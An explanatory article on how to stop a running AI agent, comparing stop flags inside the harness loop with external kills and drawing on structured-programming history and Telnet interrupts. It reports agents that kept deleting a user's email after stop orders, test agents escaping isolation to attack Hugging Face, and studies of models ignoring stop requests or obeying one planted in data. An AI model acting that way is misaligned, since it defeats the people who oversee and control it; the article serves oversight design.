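# Stopping an AI agent: a shutdown exit inside its control loop or a kill switch outside it

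## What are the two ways to stop a running agent?

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in steps, in which a language model chooses each step and ordinary software performs it. Its builders can provide two ways for a person to stop it before the task is done. The first is an exit in the agent's own code, where the program checks for a stop request and leaves its loop. The second is to stop it from outside, by having the operating system kill the program or by cutting its power. An exit in the code lets the program put half-finished work in order first, but it may fail if the code around it is faulty. Stopping the program from outside works even when it is broken, but leaves the work in whatever state it was in.

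The choice matters because agents act fast and keep running unless something stops them. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, notes that OpenAI's coding agent Codex may make hundreds of tool calls (requests to run a command, edit a file and so on) in response to one user message. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were being tested in supposed isolation reached the open internet, and 700 of them attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, and OpenAI took four more days to trace it to its own agents. Perez (2026) recounts the episode in *The Law of Stop*. He also had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm, kept 1,213, and found no stop in roughly 80% of them. That figure covers all kinds of AI systems and includes cases where a stop was never possible.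 In the cases where one was possible, the missing element was mostly legal authority for informational and economic harms, and mostly the technical means for agentic systems.

### The loop, and who does what in it

Most agents run some version of the same short loop. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) uses it to drive robots and notes that coding agents run on it too. In pseudocode, with a shutdown exit added at line 3:

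```
 1  messages = [instructions, task]
 2  while True:
 3      if stop_requested(): break
 4      messages += new_input()
 5      reply = model(messages)
 6      messages += [reply]
 7      if not reply.tool_calls: break
 8      for call in reply.tool_calls:
 9          messages += [run(call)]
10  clean_up(messages)
```

Line 1 assembles the model's standing instructions and the task into one text. Line 2 starts a loop that runs until a `break`. Line 3 checks a flag, a stored value that a person or another program can set to "stop", and exits the loop if the flag is set. Line 4 adds anything the user has typed since the last pass. Line 5 sends the whole text to the model and waits for the reply, which line 6 appends to the record. Line 7 ends the loop if the reply contains no tool calls. Lines 8 and 9 carry out the calls in turn and append each result, so that the model receives the results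 on the next pass. Line 10 runs once, after either `break`, to save the record, close connections and report unfinished work.

The model takes part only at line 5. Everything else is the harness, the ordinary program that runs the loop, calls the model and executes its tool calls. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says that "the model never runs anything on its own"; it emits a structured request, and other code acts on it. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, calls the model's reply "a request, not a decision". If the model outputs "send €1,800 to the supplier", the money moves only when the harness reaches line 9, so stopping the harness before then prevents the payment.

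Among the duties of a harness, *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) counts deciding when execution may stop. In practice most harnesses hand a good part of that duty back to the model. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) surveyed seventeen agent frameworks, the libraries from which developers build harnesses, to learn what determines whether the loop runs again. In the kits from OpenAI and Anthropic it is the test at line 7: a reply without tool calls ends the run. Some others give the model a special tool with which to declare the task finished. Either way the normal end of a run depends on what the model puts out, although Anthropic's kit also lets developers cap the number of turns. Line 3 has no such dependence. Both lines are nevertheless structured exits, meaning ways out of a loop that stand in the loop's own code and pass through its cleanup. (Programmers once disputed whether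 a loop should have more than one exit at all.)

The example throughout is an agent that pays invoices. Each invoice takes two tool calls. The first sends the payment through the bank, and the second marks the invoice as paid in the company's books. Each call has an effect, meaning a change in the world outside the program. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, treats an effect as having happened once the action passes the point where the tool can no longer revoke it by itself. For a payment, that point is the request that captures the money.

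Stopping the agent between the two calls leaves the supplier paid but the invoice recorded as unpaid, so the next run may well pay it again. Stopping it before the first call loses only time, and stopping it after the second leaves the books correct.

### Five places where a stop can enter

Ways to stop a running agent include sending text to the model, setting a flag, raising an exception (an error signal that interrupts a program's normal flow), killing the process, and cutting off something the agent needs. These methods differ in what can intercept them.

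| The stop arrives as | Where it meets the loop | Can the model intercept it? | Can the harness intercept it? | Does the cleanup at line 10 run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A message to the model | Lines 4 and 5 | Yes | Yes | If the model then ends its work |
| A flag | Line 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| An exception | Wherever the harness is waiting, mostly lines 5 and 9 | No | Yes | If the harness's authors provided for it |
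| A forced kill of the process | Anywhere | No | No | No |
| A cut of credentials, network or power | Outside the loop | No | No | Only if the process survives the cut |

One way is to send the agent a message. The user types "stop", line 4 adds the word to the text, and the model's next output may or may not be another tool call. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted stop requests into recorded agent sessions and tested seven models in 63,000 trials. When the models could check the operator's signature on the request, they failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on a set of programming tasks and 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks, where the worst model's rate was 11.7%. Without the signature check, that model's rate on the command-line tasks rose to 47.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro also made the opposite error: in 26 of 32 runs, it obeyed a stop request hidden in a data file or other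 material it had to read. On both task sets, the models responded to recorded histories and executed no commands, so the rates measure only what the models replied. The results still show that a message is a request to the model, and that anyone who can write into the model's text can make one.

The harness can also lose the message or deliver it late. Joshi describes harnesses that hold everything typed during a run until the next turn, so "stop" reaches the model after the work is finished.

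This stop is in-band, meaning it travels through the same channel as the agent's ordinary input and waits wherever that input waits. Kalin (1971), in *Implementation of Interrupt Keys*, asked how a user of the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, could interrupt a program on a distant computer. Some systems of the time sent a special character along with the typed text, but he argued that the network could not rely on this. If the distant program were stuck in a loop and reading no input, its buffers might stay full and the character might never arrive, so the interrupt could fail in just the case it was meant for. An agent in the middle of a ten-minute tool call has much the same problem, since nothing reads line 4 until the call returns. An out-of-band stop reaches the agent by a separate channel, which ordinary input cannot block or delay. Terminals wired directly to a computer had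 such a channel in their BREAK key. Postel and Reynolds (1983), in *Telnet Protocol Specification*, rebuilt it for the network with an urgent notification exempt from the flow limits on ordinary data.

The model never sees the stop flag, so it can't argue with it, provided that none of its tools can reset it. The harness still has to reach line 3, because this is a cooperative stop, which takes effect only when the running code checks for it and acts on it. A flag can be both cooperative and out-of-band, but it isn't out-of-band if the harness sets it on reading "/stop" from the same queue as the chat messages.

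The position of the check affects whether a stop can leave an invoice half done. If the model requests both calls in a single reply, lines 8 and 9 run them both before the loop returns to line 3, so a stop can't fall between them. If the model requests them in two successive replies, line 3 runs in between, and the flag can end the run after the money is sent but before the books are updated. Joshi's rule that no tool may start once the harness has accepted a stop is stricter than the pseudocode. Following it requires a check before every tool call, which prevents a late payment but also allows a stop between the two calls even when they come in one reply. Line 10 still runs after the stop and can record that the invoice is half done.

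A check at the start of a tool call doesn't stop a call already under way. In three trials, Joshi pressed Ctrl-C while his own harness, in single-command mode, was running a 30-second command. All three times, the harness immediately reported "aborted before completion", but the command still finished and took effect.

**An exception** can stop the agent without its code having to check for anything. In Python, the language of many agent frameworks, one task can cancel another, and the cancelled code receives an error at the point where it is waiting, such as for the model's reply at line 5 or the bank's answer at line 9. According to the Python documentation, the code can then clean up, or even "deny the request by suppressing the exception". The documentation discourages suppression, but cancellation is not guaranteed. An exception is therefore somewhere between a request and a forced stop,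 because it interrupts the harness but the harness can still suppress it. An exception at line 9 can also leave the harness without a record of whether the payment went through.

Some frameworks offer both a flag and immediate cancellation. *Airlock* (2026) reports that the OpenAI Agents SDK can cancel a run after the current turn, which is in effect a flag, or immediately. Immediate cancellation takes effect in asynchronous tools at the next point where they wait, but it does not stop synchronous tools.

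A **kill** can mean either of two signals that an operating system sends to end a program. On Linux, the shell command `kill` sends SIGTERM by default. The GNU manual calls this signal the normal way to "politely ask a program to terminate", and a program may handle it or ignore it. If a harness handles SIGTERM by setting the flag of line 3, the result is a cooperative stop. According to the Linux manual's *signal(7)*, no process can catch, block or ignore the other signal, SIGKILL. It produces a forced kill, in which the operating system or the hardware ends the program and none of the program's own code runs afterwards. Neither the model nor the harness can prevent this, and line 10 does not run. If the payment request has already gone to the bank, the bank will still carry it out, but the killed program will not record the payment.

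A forced kill also ends only the process it targets, or a group of processes if the sender names the group. It does not reach work on other machines. Anthropic, for instance, runs web searches and some code on its own servers, in a second loop that may go through several operations before the customer's harness gets any reply at line 5. Killing the harness during that wait does not in itself end the loop on the server.

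The last kind of stop, a **cut**, leaves the program alone and takes away what it needs in order to act. An administrator revokes the agent's password for the bank, blocks its network connection or switches off the machine. Loss of power ends a local process as surely as SIGKILL does. Revoking a credential leaves the loop running. The next payment returns an error, line 9 appends the error to the text, and the model may well try another route in its next reply. The payments still stop if that credential was the only way to make them. The order of revocation also matters, because an agent that loses access to the books before it loses access to the bank can still pay invoices but can no longer mark them as paid.

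Even a complete cut does not undo what the agent has already done. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes stopping a component from stopping the process it is part of, because other people and systems may already have acted on its output. For example, a bank may already have accepted the agent's payment order.

### Outside the model is not yet outside the harness

Advice on kill switches tends to ask for a switch "outside" the agent, which can mean outside the model's reasoning or outside the harness's code. A switch can be outside the model's reasoning and still be part of the harness. The flag at line 3 is an example, since it sits in the harness's code but nothing the model writes decides whether the `break` happens. The hooks in Anthropic's agent kit, small functions with which a developer can block a tool call before it runs, are another. Stephen Bigelow, an editor at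 the trade publication TechTarget, writes as if one kind of separation implied the other, describing a kill switch as no part of the harness and as "a separate control plane outside the model's reasoning loop".

The two boundaries guard against different failures. If the model might ignore a stop request, or mistake a line in a data file for one, a well-placed flag beyond the model's reach is enough. Such a flag could have helped the owner of an OpenClaw agent that kept deleting her email after she told it to stop. The flag doesn't help if the harness itself fails because it hangs in a tool call, its developers forgot a check, or a routine swallows the exception. Khan, who tested the stop functions of six agent frameworks, argues that a framework's own control flow is what fails, so a guarantee that doesn't depend on each framework's repairs has to lie outside that control flow.

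Moving the stop across that second boundary has a drawback, because the cleanup on line 10 is also harness code and doesn't move with it. A stop that no defect in the harness can block also gives the harness no chance to finish an invoice. If the stop comes between the two calls, somebody will have to find out from the bank whether the supplier has been paid.

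## What was the programmers' dispute about early exits, and how much of it applies?

The stop check at line 3 gives the agent loop a second exit, since line 7 already ends the run when the model requests no more tool calls. This breaks the single-exit rule, an old programming discipline under which a program should leave a loop or function at only one place, normally its end. The rule grew out of a dispute in the 1960s and 1970s over the `goto` statement, which makes a program continue from whatever line carries a given label. Both sides thought hard about what goes wrong when a program leaves a piece of work early, so their arguments are a natural place to look for advice on stopping an agent.

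### Doing without goto

In 1966 Corrado Böhm and Giuseppe Jacopini proved that programmers can in principle do without `goto`. Every flowchart has an equivalent program made of three forms: one step after another, a choice between two steps, and a loop that repeats a step while a condition holds. The conversion may add true-or-false values that the program sets and tests to track which path it took. Textbooks often credit the pair with a neater theorem, which needs only one loop and one extra whole-number variable. In *The birth of control structures*, Leroy (2024) traces the simple proof of that version to a 1967 letter by D. C. Cooper.

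The proof is a recipe. Number the pieces of the program, keep the number of the next piece in a variable, and have one loop run whichever piece is due until the number is 0. Applied to the agent loop, it gives this:

```
pc = 1
while pc != 0:
    if pc == 1:
        pc = 0 if stop_requested() else 2
    elif pc == 2:
        reply = ask_model()              # lines 4 to 6
        pc = 3 if reply.tool_calls else 0
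    elif pc == 3:
        run_calls(reply)                 # lines 8 and 9
        pc = 1
clean_up()
```

The program now leaves its loop only when the test in the second line fails, so it obeys the single-exit rule. But it is harder to follow than the original, and it still contains both early exits, as the two places where `pc` can become 0. In *Go To Statement Considered Harmful*, the letter that made the dispute famous, Dijkstra (1968) advised against mechanical conversions like this because the new flowchart can't be expected to be clearer than the old one.

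### What Dijkstra objected to

Dijkstra objected that `goto` makes programmers lose track of where they are in a program's run. A programmer writes a text, but the process that happens when a machine runs it has to be right, and people are poor at picturing processes in time. It should therefore be easy to match a place in the text to a moment in the run. Dijkstra asked what one would have to record about a process "stopped after an arbitrary action" in order to run it again to the very same point.

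In a plain sequence of steps, the position in the text is enough to show how far the program has got. If the program calls procedures, a reader also needs to know which call it is in, and if it has loops, how many times each has repeated. For example, an invoice agent might be at the second tool call of its third pass. A reader can't describe progress this way in a program full of unrestrained `goto` statements. It is still possible to count every action since the start, but that number doesn't help anyone understand the program.

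The address matters because a variable's meaning depends on it. Dijkstra's example is a program that counts the people in a room by adding one to *n* whenever somebody enters. After a person enters but before the program raises *n*, the count is one short. The invoice agent's books are similarly wrong between its two tool calls, but anyone who knows how far the agent has got won't be misled by them.

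An early exit passes this test, so the single-exit rule is stricter than the letter its defenders cite. After the `break` at line 3, the position in the text and the number of passes still determine exactly where the run ended. Dijkstra accepted that programmers might need further forms, including "abortion clauses", provided that one could still describe the process's progress in a manageable way. He also remembered reading advice to keep `goto` for "alarm exits".

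### Loops that want to end in the middle

Donald Knuth took a middle position in *Structured Programming with go to Statements*, a long 1974 survey that worked through examples with and without `goto`. He observed that the loops he met in practice often ran some code S, made a test B, exited if the test succeeded, and otherwise ran more code T before repeating. Roberts (1995), in *Loop Exits and Structured Programming*, quotes the passage and gives the standard case, in which S reads a value, B checks for the end of the data, and T processes the value. Without line 3, the agent loop has the same form, with S getting the model's reply, B checking whether it lacks tool calls, and T running the calls.

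A plain `while` loop has its test at the top, so the programmer has to write S twice, once before the loop and once at the end of its body. If S is a model call, somebody who later adds a spending limit to one copy may well forget the other. Knuth considered new notations that would avoid the copy. One of them, quoted in Wordyard (2006), was "turn on begin S; when B drop out; T; end", a play on "turn on, tune in, drop out", a slogan popular in 1967.

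Knuth also took up Charles Zahn's proposal for loops with named exits. Ledgard (1974), in *A Genealogy of Control Structures*, describes a loop that runs until one of several events occurs, followed by code that handles whichever event occurred. In this style, the agent loop would read roughly as follows.

```
loop until stopped or finished:
    if stop_requested(): stopped
    reply = ask_model()
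    if not reply.tool_calls: finished
    run_calls(reply)
then case
    stopped:   list the invoices still to pay
    finished:  report that the work is complete
```

The names would be useful in a harness. Line 10 of the original loop runs after either exit, so its author has to determine which exit was taken before the program can report the right outcome.

S. Rao Kosaraju's question, also in 1974, was what programmers lose if they may not add variables. In Ledgard's account of the results, a conversion may copy and rearrange code but may bring in no new variable, action or test. On those terms, some loops of the form test, action, test, action, with an exit at each test, have no equivalent made only of sequence, choice and plain `while` loops. The agent loop has this form once line 3 is in it. Without line 3 there is only one exit, which a second copy of the model call can handle. Adding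 the stop check is what forces the programmer to choose between a `break` and an extra variable. (The result treats actions and tests as sealed boxes, so a programmer who knows what is in them may still find a neater way.)

Kosaraju showed that loops with three exits can do things that loops with two can't, and that each additional exit extends what loops can do. But a program that can leave any number of nested loops in one jump can match every flowchart without added variables.

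Joshi's rule requires an agent to check for a stop before every tool call. That check belongs inside the inner loop at line 8, and a stop there has to end both loops. Leroy's *Early programming languages* lists languages that have such exits, including Java, Ada and Rust, where the programmer labels a loop and breaks out of it by name. Python's `break` leaves only the innermost loop. In the invoice agent this is harmless if the flag stays set, because the outer loop returns to line 3 and exits there. If other code clears the flag first, the agent goes back to work. Putting both loops in one function and stopping with `return` avoids that.

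Ledgard was unimpressed by this. He argued that programmers seldom convert one program into another; they solve a problem afresh with whatever forms they have. He had long believed that the plain forms were too few, and to prove it he chose a problem about looking up names in a compiler, which seemed to need jumps out of two nested loops. He then found a solution with ordinary `while` loops that compared well with the one he had meant to recommend. "Frankly, I have not found such an example problem", he concluded. Knuth had also argued that `goto` saves time, but Ledgard thought that was a problem for better compilers to solve. Ledgard's point applies to the agent loop too. An extra variable called `stopped` adds little complexity and doesn't by itself make a harness unsafe, so the choice depends on which version programmers get right.

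### One search written three ways

Much of the argument concerned searching a table. Knuth and Floyd used this example in *Notes on Avoiding GO TO Statements* (1970), and Roberts returned to it twenty-five years later. Suppose the agent locks the books so that nobody changes them while it searches their *n* entries for an invoice. It must unlock them afterwards.

```
def find_with_flag(books, n, wanted):
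    i = 0
    found = False
    while i < n and not found:
        if books[i] == wanted:
            found = True
        else:
            i = i + 1
    unlock(books)
    return i if found else None

def find_with_break(books, n, wanted):
    i = 0
    while i < n:
        if books[i] == wanted:
            break
        i = i + 1
    unlock(books)
    return i if i < n else None

def find_with_return(books, n, wanted):
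    i = 0
    while i < n:
        if books[i] == wanted:
            unlock(books)
            return i
        i = i + 1
    unlock(books)
    return None
```

In all three versions, at the start of every pass, no entry before position *i* is the wanted one. Programmers call such a statement a loop invariant and use it to prove what is true when the loop ends.

In the version with the flag, the loop ends when its condition fails, so either `found` is true or *i* has reached *n*. A reader can tell this from the `while` line alone, which is the best argument for the single-exit rule. But concluding from "`found` is true" that entry *i* is the invoice requires a second invariant that ties the flag to the entry, and a programmer who sets the flag in the wrong place breaks it.

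With `break`, there is no flag to keep up to date. After the loop, either *i* equals *n* or entry *i* is the invoice, but the reader has to find the `break` in the body to learn of the second possibility. This is easy in a five-line loop with one `break`, but becomes tedious when there are six in two hundred lines. The `return` version lets the reader conclude the most after the loop, because the program gets there only if the invoice is missing.

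The `return` version needs more cleanup code, however. The flag and the `break` both lead to a single `unlock`, but the early `return` needs its own. If the programmer forgets it, the books stay locked after every successful search. The problem grows with the number of things to clean up. Leroy shows a C function that opens a file and then reserves memory, and may fail at several points. With early returns, the code that releases the file appears three times. The usual C idiom instead uses `goto` to send each failure to the right place in a single cleanup sequence at the end. The function then releases only what it had acquired, and the cleanup is easier to get right. Many newer languages have a `finally` block, which runs however the program leaves the code above it, so one copy of the cleanup serves every exit.

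The agent loop is of the `break` kind. Both its exits are outside lines 8 and 9, so no tool call is under way at line 10, provided that `run` waits for each call to finish. An invoice may still be half done, because the model may request the invoice's two calls in separate replies. The author can rule that out by moving the stop check to a point that the program reaches only between invoices.

### The students and the rule

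Supporters of early exits also looked for evidence. Roberts, who taught programming at Stanford, relied mainly on two student studies. In the early 1980s Elliot Soloway, Jeffrey Bonar and Kate Ehrlich at Yale asked students to write a program that averages a list of integers ending in a special marker value. One group used standard Pascal, a teaching language that has no exits from the middle of a loop. The other used a variant whose only loop had such an exit, which they had seen for just a few minutes. At every level of experience, the students with the new loop were more likely to write a correct program. Roberts gives no group sizes or percentages.

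Henry Shapiro's 1980 study used the search problem. Of 42 students who tried to write it without jumping out of the loop, seven succeeded. Every student who used a counting loop and jumped out when the search succeeded got it right, even though Pascal required `goto` for the jump. Soloway's results are less striking, but his comparison is sounder because the researchers decided who used which loop. Roberts disagrees and considers Shapiro's figures far more conclusive. However, Shapiro's students seem to have picked their own approach, so the better programmers may have picked the easier one, and Shapiro himself called the study informal.

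Roberts found that three of the five best-selling Pascal textbooks gave a version of the same search that works in its original setting but fails on an empty list once a student adapts it to lists of any length. More than 2,500 students had taken Stanford's first course in three years, and the teaching assistants had not reported the feared overuse of `break`. Roberts knew of no study that found otherwise.

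All this concerns beginners writing very short programs, not shutdown, but it gives anyone writing a harness some reason to prefer a direct exit at line 3 to a flag that several conditions must check.

Some programmers still defend the rule. Bertrand Meyer, who designed the language Eiffel, writes in *Reading Notes* that today's programs are "still an orgy of gotos", because he considers a `break` or a second `return` to be a `goto` under another name. He exempts Eiffel from the charge. He thinks multiple returns are especially bad, since each is in effect a jump from one routine into another, and he recommends Ian Joyner's summary of why every routine should have one entry and one exit. A Central Connecticut State University course text tells students to regard `break` and `continue` (which skips to the next pass) "as poison", on the ground that Böhm and Jacopini showed that nothing is lost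 without them.

That last argument is weak. Roberts compares it with the fact that the logical operator *nand* can replace *and*, *or* and *not*, which is vital to chip designers but useless to programmers. Meyer also goes too far when he equates `break` with `goto`. A `goto` can jump into the middle of a loop from outside, and then the reader can't tell how the program got there. Leroy explains that `break`, `continue` and `return` never do this, so every loop still has a single entry point. Meyer's objection to multiple returns is stronger, at least when a function does its cleanup at the end and an early `return` skips it.

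Standards for safety-critical software adopted the rule with varying strictness. The 2012 edition of MISRA C, a set of rules for C programs that began in the car industry, advised that a function have a single exit at its end and that no more than one `break` or `goto` terminate a loop. The agent loop has two such statements, so it would go against that advice. ISO 26262, the standard for functional safety in road vehicles, recommends one entry and one exit for each function. An encyclopedia article on Knowledge (XXG), however, calls the requirement obsolete in languages with exceptions and automatic cleanup. In Python, almost any line can raise an exception, so a function with one `return` still has many exits.

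### A kill has no line in the program

Every exit discussed so far is a statement that somebody wrote at a particular place in the program. Even a `goto` runs only when the program reaches it, and it jumps only to a label in the program's text. A forced kill, which appears nowhere in that text, can stop the program at any point. A flowchart showing it would need an arrow to the outside from every box, and also from points in the middle of boxes, because a single line of Python is many machine instructions.

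| | Does it stand in the program's text? | What determines the moment? | What runs next? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `break` | Yes | The program's own progress | The code after the loop |
| `return` | Yes | The program's own progress | The caller |
| `goto` | Yes | The program's own progress | The code at the label |
| Hardware interrupt | No | A device | A handler, then the program again |
| Forced kill | No | A person or another program | Nothing of the program |

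The closest thing to a kill in Dijkstra's own work is the interrupt, which he had struggled with a decade before his letter. *My recollections of operating system design* describes how early computers detected outside events, such as a printer finishing its line. A program could check at intervals, much as the harness does at line 3, but frequent checks slowed the computation and rare ones delayed the response. With an interrupt, separate hardware watched the devices while the program ran at full speed. When an event occurred, the hardware interrupted the program after the current instruction and later let it resume as if it had never stopped.

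Around 1957, Bram Loopstra and Carel Scholten proposed adding interrupts to the X1, a computer they were designing. Dijkstra panicked, by his own account, and held up the decision for three months. Interrupts came at unpredictable moments, so the same program could behave differently on each run, and he didn't see how he would ever track down a bug. He then tried to prove that the machine could always save enough of its state to resume an interrupted computation correctly, but proved that it couldn't. Only after Loopstra and Scholten changed the hardware could he devise a demonstrably correct way to save and restore the state. For years afterwards he kept finding flaws in other people's interrupt designs.

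An interrupt is less disruptive than a kill because it is designed to let the program continue. A kill ends the program without saving its state. If hardware had to be redesigned to make unpredictable pauses safe, there is little reason to expect an unpredictable end to be safe by default.

Dijkstra's worry about the person entering the room therefore applies more strongly to a kill than to any early exit. Between the payment and its entry in the books, the books don't agree with the bank. A programmer can put a `break` where they do agree, and has one or two such places to check, but if somebody may kill the program, the programmer has to consider every point at which it might be stopped and make sure that whoever comes next can repair what they find.

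The cleanup problem also applies, and it is harder to fix after a kill. If an early `return` leaves the books locked, the programmer can fix the function by adding another `unlock` or a `finally` block. After a kill, none of the function's remaining lines will run, so another program has to release the lock, or the agent's next run has to start by looking for old locks.

In his 1968 letter, Dijkstra asked what one must record to bring a stopped process back to the same point. The operator of a killed agent also faces this question in practice. The record has to survive outside the program's memory, and it has to cover more than Dijkstra needed, because he was thinking of computations that one can repeat without harm. Rerunning an invoice agent to the point where it was killed would pay the suppliers twice.

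The complaints about readability don't apply to a kill switch, because it adds no code to the loop for a reader to trace. The students' difficulty with flags doesn't apply either, because the loop contains no code for the kill that a programmer could get wrong. A kill switch's resemblance to `goto` is therefore not enough reason to reject it.

Roberts and Meyer disagree about how a program should leave a loop, but neither had reason to consider a program that never reaches its exit. The single-exit version of the agent loop ends only if the program sets `pc` to 0. If the bank's server never answers and `run_calls` waits forever, `pc` stays at 3 and the loop never ends.

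## What happens when the loop itself must read the stop?

A stop check does nothing until the loop reaches it. Even if everything works, that can take a few seconds, and an agent can pay several invoices in that time.

A cooperative stop can be a flag or a message. The flag at line 3 only requires the harness code to work, but a message added at line 4 also requires the model to comply.

### How long the agent keeps going

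The worst moment to set the flag is just after the harness has checked it, because the harness then makes a whole pass through the loop before it checks again. Suppose that the model takes *m* seconds to reply and that the *k* tool calls in its reply take *t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₖ seconds, one after another. The longest wait *D* is then

*D* = *m* + *t*₁ + *t*₂ + … + *t*ₖ

and all *k* calls can take effect during it. A harness that runs the calls side by side shortens the wait to *m* plus the longest call, but just as many effects can land.

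Suppose the invoice agent's model takes 6 seconds to reply and each tool call takes 2 seconds. One reply calls for ten tool calls, which pay five invoices of €1,800 each and enter them in the books. The longest wait is then 6 + 10 × 2 = 26 seconds, long enough for €9,000 to leave the account after the stop request. If the stop request comes at a random moment, the wait averages 13 seconds, and on average six or seven of the ten calls finish after the request.

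A message takes longer, up to 32 seconds, because it waits up to 26 seconds for line 4 and another 6 for the model's reply. If the model doesn't comply, another batch of calls follows. One model in *ShutdownMod*, without the signature check, failed to comply 47.5% of the time. If each reply independently had that chance of failure, the agent would run another 0.9 batches on average, or nine calls, before it stopped. The real average could be higher, since a model that has ignored a stop once may well ignore it again.

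The harness can shorten the wait for a flag by checking it more often:

| Where the harness checks the flag | Longest wait | Most calls that can still take effect | Can the stop leave an invoice half done? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line 3 only | 26 s | 10 | No |
| Line 3 and before each invoice | 6 s | 2 | No |
| Line 3 and before each call | 6 s | 1 | Yes |

Checking before every call is no faster here than checking before every invoice, because the longest gap between checks is the model's 6 seconds either way. It prevents at most one more call, and that call may be the one that would have corrected the books. This agent should therefore check before each invoice. The drawback is that the harness needs information about which calls belong together, which a general-purpose harness doesn't have.

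These figures assume that every pass takes equally long. Real tool calls vary a great deal, and a request is more likely to fall in a long pass than in a short one. If nine passes take 10 seconds each and a tenth takes ten minutes, the average pass lasts 69 seconds, but a request at a random moment waits more than four minutes on average. If a call never returns, the wait has no limit. A time limit on each call restores one: at 30 seconds per call, the longest wait is 306 seconds with a check at line 3 alone and 60 seconds with a check before each invoice. (A payment call that runs out of time may still have gone through.)

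### The inbox that an agent would not stop deleting

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was the owner mentioned earlier whose agent kept deleting her email after she told it to stop. Her agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that people install on their own computers and direct through chat apps. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts of February 2026 and describes her screenshot of the chat. She had asked the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the harness replaces older parts of the model's text with a summary to make room. By her account, her instruction got lost in the process.

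The agent began deleting emails. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what was going on. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, one of them with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes her telling the agent afterwards that it hadn't stopped until she "killed all the processes on the host". The press accounts are based on her own posts, so the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes the events as something she reported.

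The agent answered that it remembered the instruction and had violated it. This doesn't refute her explanation, because her question had just repeated the instruction, and a model's later output is poor evidence of what its context contained during the run.

Yue's posts explain why the deleting began, but not why three orders failed to end it. OpenClaw's code suggests an answer, though this is an inference that assumes she ran a version from shortly before the fix. In OpenClaw, a program called the gateway receives chat messages and checks whether each one is a command to abort the run before passing it to the agent. The old code, visible in OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, recognised only "/stop", "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt". Capitals made no difference, but the command had to be the whole message, and even an exclamation mark after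 it prevented a match. The word "stop" alone should have aborted the run, but none of Yue's messages matched, so the gateway would have passed even "STOP OPENCLAW" to the model as ordinary text.

What happened to such text depended on a setting. OpenClaw's *Command queue* described the main options in May 2026:

- **Steer** held a message until the current tool calls had finished and then gave it to the model before its next reply.
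- **Followup** held it until the whole run had ended.
- **Collect** did the same, but combined all waiting messages into one.
- **Interrupt** aborted the run and started a new one with the latest message.

Steer was the default by then, but the default in February may have been different. If Yue's agent used steer, the model probably received her orders after running another command or two and carried on anyway. If it used followup or collect, the model would not have seen them until its run had ended. Her screenshot is consistent with both. The queue also held at most twenty messages and replaced the oldest with a summary when it overflowed, so if she sent enough complaints, the earliest could have been lost in summary, as her first instruction was.

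### A longer list of stop words

The fix came in version 2026.2.24, numbered for the day after Yue's post. In the notes to its first test release, OpenClaw (2026) lists new stop phrases such as "stop openclaw", "stop agent" and "please stop", adds equivalents in other languages, and allows punctuation at the end. The code change also added "stop don't do anything", Yue's exact second order. In that change, her first order, "do not do that", was still a test case for text that should *not* stop the agent, but the release notes list it as a trigger. The incident very probably prompted the change, though neither document mentions her.

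The gateway still requires the phrase to be the whole message. "Please stop deleting my email" matches none of the phrases in the code change, so it would go to the model. The strictness makes sense because a user who writes "stop my newsletter subscriptions" wants the agent to do something. But it means that two messages with the same meaning can take different routes. The user can't tell which route a message will take, and few people will remember the list of phrases in an emergency.

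OpenClaw has since made ordinary messages reach the model sooner too. According to its *Steering queue*, as of November 2026, the harness now checks for new messages between tool calls if it is running the calls one at a time. When a message arrives, the harness lets the current call finish, skips the rest of the batch and gives the model the message. It always runs the first call of a batch, and it skips none when it runs the calls in parallel.

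With the invoice agent's timings, a message would now reach the model within 8 seconds instead of 26, and the model would finish replying within 14 seconds of the message being sent. But if the message came while the model was preparing its batch of calls, the harness would still run the first call, which sends a payment, and skip the second, which records it. The model would then have to work out whether "stop" allows it to record the payment.

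The same documentation warns that asking the agent to stop in ordinary language does not confirm that the run has stopped. The recognised stop commands use a separate cancellation path, which reports what happened. By October, OpenClaw's *Command queue* also specified that, in a full stop, the gateway cancels waiting messages before the active run. If it cancelled the run first, the end of that run could release the next message and restart the agent.

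### Telnet and the full buffer

Telnet's designers had to separate signals from text in much the same way. Postel and Reynolds used the network transport protocol's urgent notification, which could get past a full buffer, but the remote computer still had to deal with a backlog of typed text. Their remedy for a "runaway" process, called Synch, therefore combines the notification with a marker in the text called the Data Mark. When the notification arrives, the receiving program reads ahead through the backlog, discards ordinary text and acts only on a few commands. One is Interrupt Process, which invokes whatever the remote system uses to stop a program. The receiver returns to normal reading when it reaches the Data Mark.

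Postel and Reynolds give an example close to Yue's. Suppose a protocol running on top of Telnet uses the word STOP as a command, but the server is busy with earlier commands and STOP would have to wait behind them. The user's system should first send Interrupt Process and a Synch, then STOP. The notification wakes the Telnet program, and Interrupt Process wakes the program above it, which can then read STOP.

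Later rules for internet hosts, reproduced in Connected: An Internet Encyclopedia, required servers to support Interrupt Process even if they already accepted Control-C in the typed text. The reason was that the separate signal might be stronger. A chat app for agents could similarly offer a stop button that doesn't depend on wording.

Synch ensures only that the signal arrives. A remote system was allowed to ignore Interrupt Process if it gave its own users no way to interrupt a program. Similarly, an agent's model may receive the stop message and not comply.

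### Whether models obey a stop they have read

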